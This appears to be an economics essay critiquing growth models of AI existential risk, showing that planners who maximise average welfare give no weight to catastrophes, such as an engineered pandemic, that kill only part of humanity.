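Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster technological progress makes humanity less safe. In their model, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If society stopped at a dangerous level, the yearly chance would never fall, and a catastrophe would eventually happen. Society may therefore be safer if it moves through the dangerous levels quickly.

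Suppose a dangerous period of technological development carries a yearly risk of 0.1% and lasts 50 years at today's pace. The total risk is about 5%. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 2.5%. Wealth also helps because, as people become richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and a long future is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. Risk can then rise at first and later fall, even if the planner is impatient.

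The argument is weaker when the danger comes from making a discovery rather than from possessing it, as with an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. If the risk is proportional to the speed of progress, going faster concentrates the risk in fewer years but does not directly change the total. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

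Their planner's objective includes a probability of survival and a utility of consumption, but no population. In the earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) describes a "selfish" representative agent who ignores the growing population, and adds that including it would only lower the discount rate. He also assumes that a catastrophe reduces utility to zero forever, even if it kills most people rather than everyone. His formula alone would not give that result, because it depends on consumption per person, so utility would not fall if the survivors consumed as before.

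An average planner who grows richer will spend more on preventing extinction, but will never spend anything just to prevent the deaths of part of the population. The yearly risk of such a partial loss therefore need not fall as society becomes richer, even if the risk of extinction does. A partial loss can also make the dangerous period longer. If people still do the research and half of them die, technology at first advances at half its old speed, and in the example the remaining risk of extinction could come close to doubling. This gives even an average planner a reason to prevent a partial loss, unless machines do all the research.

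### Four models without a partial loss

| Model | Whose welfare counts | Can a catastrophe kill only some people? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (2023) | Everyone alive at each date | No | Adopt if extinction risk is below 4.9% (γ = 2) |
| Jones (2025) | One person, over their own life | No | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years |
| Growiec and Prettner (2026) | Average person at each date | No | Adopt if immediate extinction risk is below 0.28% (γ = 1.5) |
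| Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) | Representative person | No | Some technological growth usually lowers total risk |

None of the 2025 and 2026 papers in the table includes an outcome in which some people die and others survive. Other recent models may, since economists are adding to this literature quickly. In 2016 Jones had already modeled technologies that kill people, and Aschenbrenner describes the deaths in that model as individual mortality that society can reduce by buying life-saving goods. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarizes the result as a "pivot to safety", in which a richer society accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival. Martin and Pindyck's pandemics also kill only part of the population, but their model does not include the choice to adopt or reject a risky technology.

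### Adding a partial loss to Jones's rule

Jones's model needs one change to include a partial loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and a 20% chance of killing half of humanity, and that otherwise nobody dies. Assume for now that survivors consume what they would have consumed anyway and that the population then grows at its old rate, so the effective discount rate stays at 2%.

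For the total planner, the expected share of welfare lost is

δ + q × ψ = 2% + 20% × 50% = 12%

where q is the chance of the partial loss. With γ = 2, the cutoff is 4.9%, so the planner rejects the AI. The average planner puts the cost of the partial loss at zero, counts 2% and accepts. In terms of welfare, the AI is worth 0.88 × 341.7 = 300.7 to the total planner and 0.98 × 341.7 = 334.8 to the average planner, compared with 325 without it.

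If the survivors inherit the capital of an automated economy, each consumes twice as much, and the expected loss falls from 2% to 1.8% for a planner who maximizes average welfare and from 12% to 11.9% for one who maximizes total welfare.

The planners can disagree even when the chance is below 20%. With a 2% chance of extinction and γ = 2, the total planner rejects the AI if the chance of losing half the population is above 5.8%, or if the chance of losing a tenth is above 29%. The average planner accepts the AI whatever those chances are.

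With γ = 1.01, the cutoff is 35% and both planners accept the AI. The total planner would reject it only if the chance of losing half the population were above 66%. With γ = 3, the cutoff is 1.9% and both planners reject the AI, because the 2% chance of extinction alone exceeds the cutoff. If the chance of extinction were 1%, the average planner would accept the AI, and the total planner would again disagree if the chance of losing half the population were above 1.8%.

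The case of γ = 3 also has a perverse result when the survivors inherit the capital. The average planner then counts a loss of 1.89% against a cutoff of 1.88% and rejects the AI. If the chance that half of humanity dies rises from 20% to 24% and nothing else changes, the AI's score improves enough that the planner accepts it.

In the main example with γ = 2, a planner who weights each date by N^ν rejects the AI if ν is above about 0.22. Even a fairly weak concern for population size would therefore change the average planner's decision.

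*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a forum post by harsimony (2024), tries other weights on population in Jones's model, though only with extinction as the danger. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable chance of extinction is 52% when welfare is proportional to population, 36% when it is proportional to the logarithm of population, and 8% with a weight that levels off faster. With the logarithm, a partial loss would count for very little. The logarithm of eight billion falls by only 3% when half the people die, so in the main example the planner counts 2.6% and accepts the AI. The result also depends on the unit, because if population is measured in billions, its logarithm falls by a third when the population halves from eight to four.

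### When the AI also makes people live longer

Jones's cutoffs are highest when AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%. Fewer deaths mean a larger population later, which lowers the effective discount rate of a planner who maximizes total welfare from 2% to 1.5%.

The average planner gets no such benefit. Average utility at each date does not depend on how long people live, so the discount rate stays at 2% and the cutoff does not change. This planner ignores the deaths that an AI prevents as well as those it causes.

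| | Total planner: expected loss and cutoff | Total planner's verdict | Average planner: expected loss and cutoff | Average planner's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality unchanged, γ = 1.01 | 12% against 35% | Accept | 2% against 35% | Accept |
| Mortality unchanged, γ = 2 | 12% against 4.9% | Reject | 2% against 4.9% | Accept |
| Mortality unchanged, γ = 3 | 12% against 1.9% | Reject | 2% against 1.9% | Reject |
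| Mortality halved, γ = 1.01 | 12% against 57% | Accept | 2% against 35% | Accept |
| Mortality halved, γ = 2 | 12% against 29% | Accept | 2% against 4.9% | Accept |
| Mortality halved, γ = 3 | 12% against 26.5% | Accept | 2% against 1.9% | Reject |

In the last row, the planner who maximizes total welfare accepts the AI and the one who maximizes average welfare rejects it. Maximizing average welfare makes a planner more willing to risk a catastrophe that leaves survivors, but less willing to accept an AI whose main benefit is longer life.

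Jones gives a simple example of how much an increase in lifespan can matter. A fixed number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed time, and the planner does not discount the future. If an AI doubles the length of life, the population doubles too, and the total planner accepts up to a 50% chance of extinction. The average planner would accept no risk for this change. A planner who averaged welfare over whole lives would agree with the total planner here, because each life would contain twice as much welfare.

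The total objective can justify very large losses of life when AI lowers mortality. With γ = 2, a 2% chance of extinction and halved mortality, the total planner accepts the AI unless the chance of losing half of humanity is above 54%. With γ = 1.01, the planner accepts it even if half of humanity is certain to die whenever extinction does not occur, because the expected loss of 51% is below the cutoff of 57%. The planner accepts larger losses when the discount rate is low. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate with AI almost to zero, an AI that brings infinite consumption and halves mortality is worth a 91% chance of extinction, even with γ = 3.

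### Why a pandemic fits better than a war

The average planner's indifference depends on what happens to the survivors. An engineered pandemic kills people but leaves machines, buildings and power lines standing, so it is close to the case in which capital per survivor rises. The Black Death also killed people without destroying physical capital. A nuclear war would also destroy much of the capital, and radiation and fires could ruin farmland.

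The modelers mention engineered viruses as a danger. In a 2025 paper, Jones imagines a datacenter full of expert AI systems inventing a virus ten times as deadly and as virulent as smallpox. In slides from August 2025, Jones lists bad actors designing an extremely lethal virus whose symptoms appear only after three weeks. Growiec and Prettner mention deadly pathogens and nuclear escalation as ways AI could add to the background risk of extinction.

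The next table applies several versions of the disaster to the main example, with γ = 2, a 2% chance of extinction and a 20% chance that half of humanity dies. The cutoff is 4.9%.

| What happens to survivors' consumption | Average planner's expected loss | Total planner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the path with AI | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Doubles permanently | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Halves for five years, then runs at twice the path with AI | 2.1% | 12.0% |
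| Stays at today's level at first, then grows at the old 2% a year | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| Falls by 60%, then grows at 2% a year | 5.2% | 13.6% |

The third row, with consumption halved for five years, roughly represents a severe pandemic. Covid-19 lowered output by several percent without damaging any capital, and a pandemic that killed half the population would disrupt production far more. The average planner's result still barely changes. In the fourth row, the AI brings no benefits after the disaster, and the average planner still accepts.

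The last row, which is closer to a nuclear war, is the only one in which the average planner rejects the AI. The planner's verdict changes at a 57% fall in consumption. An average planner would therefore pay to prevent a war that killed half of humanity and made the survivors much poorer, but would pay nothing to prevent a pandemic that killed as many people and made the survivors richer.

All these results depend on survivors being able to run the capital they inherit. If losing half the engineers stopped the power stations, a pandemic would look more like the last row. Irrigation works in medieval Egypt failed for a similar reason. The assumption that capital stays intact is therefore most plausible for a pandemic in an economy that machines can keep running by themselves, which is what Growiec and Prettner assume after an AI takeover.

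### What the modelers could reply

The most natural reply is that the models concern only extinction. Jones states that the AI kills every human with probability δ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. Under that definition the cutoffs are correct, and the choice of objective needs only the footnote it usually gets.

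Using a cutoff to decide about a real AI becomes a problem when the model behind it leaves out partial losses. Leaving them out gives them zero weight, as the average objective does when survivors consume as before. In the main example, a total planner who considered only extinction would count a 2% risk and accept the AI, like the average planner. Jones's use of the total objective doesn't help unless the calculation includes partial losses.

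The estimates used in these models don't always separate the two kinds of disaster either. Growiec and Prettner cite a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that puts the chance of human extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about three percentage points. Almost extinction is a partial loss. Grouping it with extinction makes little difference under the total objective, because at ordinary discount rates losing 99% of people reduces welfare nearly as much as losing everyone. Under the average objective, how the 5% is split between the two matters a great deal.

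Jones could give a better reply by reinterpreting δ as the expected share of the population that the AI kills, so that the planner compares 12% with 4.9%. He already treats a 10% death toll as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. In slides from November 2025, he compares dying of cancer with dying because of AI and concludes that "just total risk" matters (Jones, 2025). The reinterpretation works well for his own models, which use either the total objective or one person's expected utility. It would not work for Growiec and Prettner's formula as written, because an average over survivors gives deaths in a partial catastrophe a different weight from deaths in an extinction.

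The reinterpretation also assumes that the lost population never recovers. If the gap closed at 1% a year, losing half of humanity would reduce future welfare by 33% instead of 50%, and the total planner's expected loss would fall from 12% to 8.6%, still well above the cutoff. The planner would accept the AI only if the gap closed at about 5% a year, which would halve it in 14 years.

Partial losses still matter to a planner who cares mostly about the distant future, even though extinction is much worse. At an effective discount rate of 0.1%, with recovery at 1% a year, losing half of humanity reduces future welfare by only 4.5%. But the cutoff also falls, from 4.9% to 0.54% with γ = 2, because a patient planner has more to lose and little to gain from reaching the utility ceiling sooner. A 20% chance of the partial loss then reduces expected future welfare by 0.9%, which is enough to reject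 the AI even with no risk of extinction.

Jones could also point out that the probabilities are invented, as are his own yearly extinction risks, which he calls "completely made up". Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that AI will kill half of humanity, and the example doesn't show whether to build one. But for γ = 2 and a 2% chance of extinction, the total planner's decision changes when the chance of losing half the population reaches 5.8%. If the survivors consume as before, no probability of such a disaster changes the average planner's decision. Better estimates of that probability would therefore help only the total planner decide.
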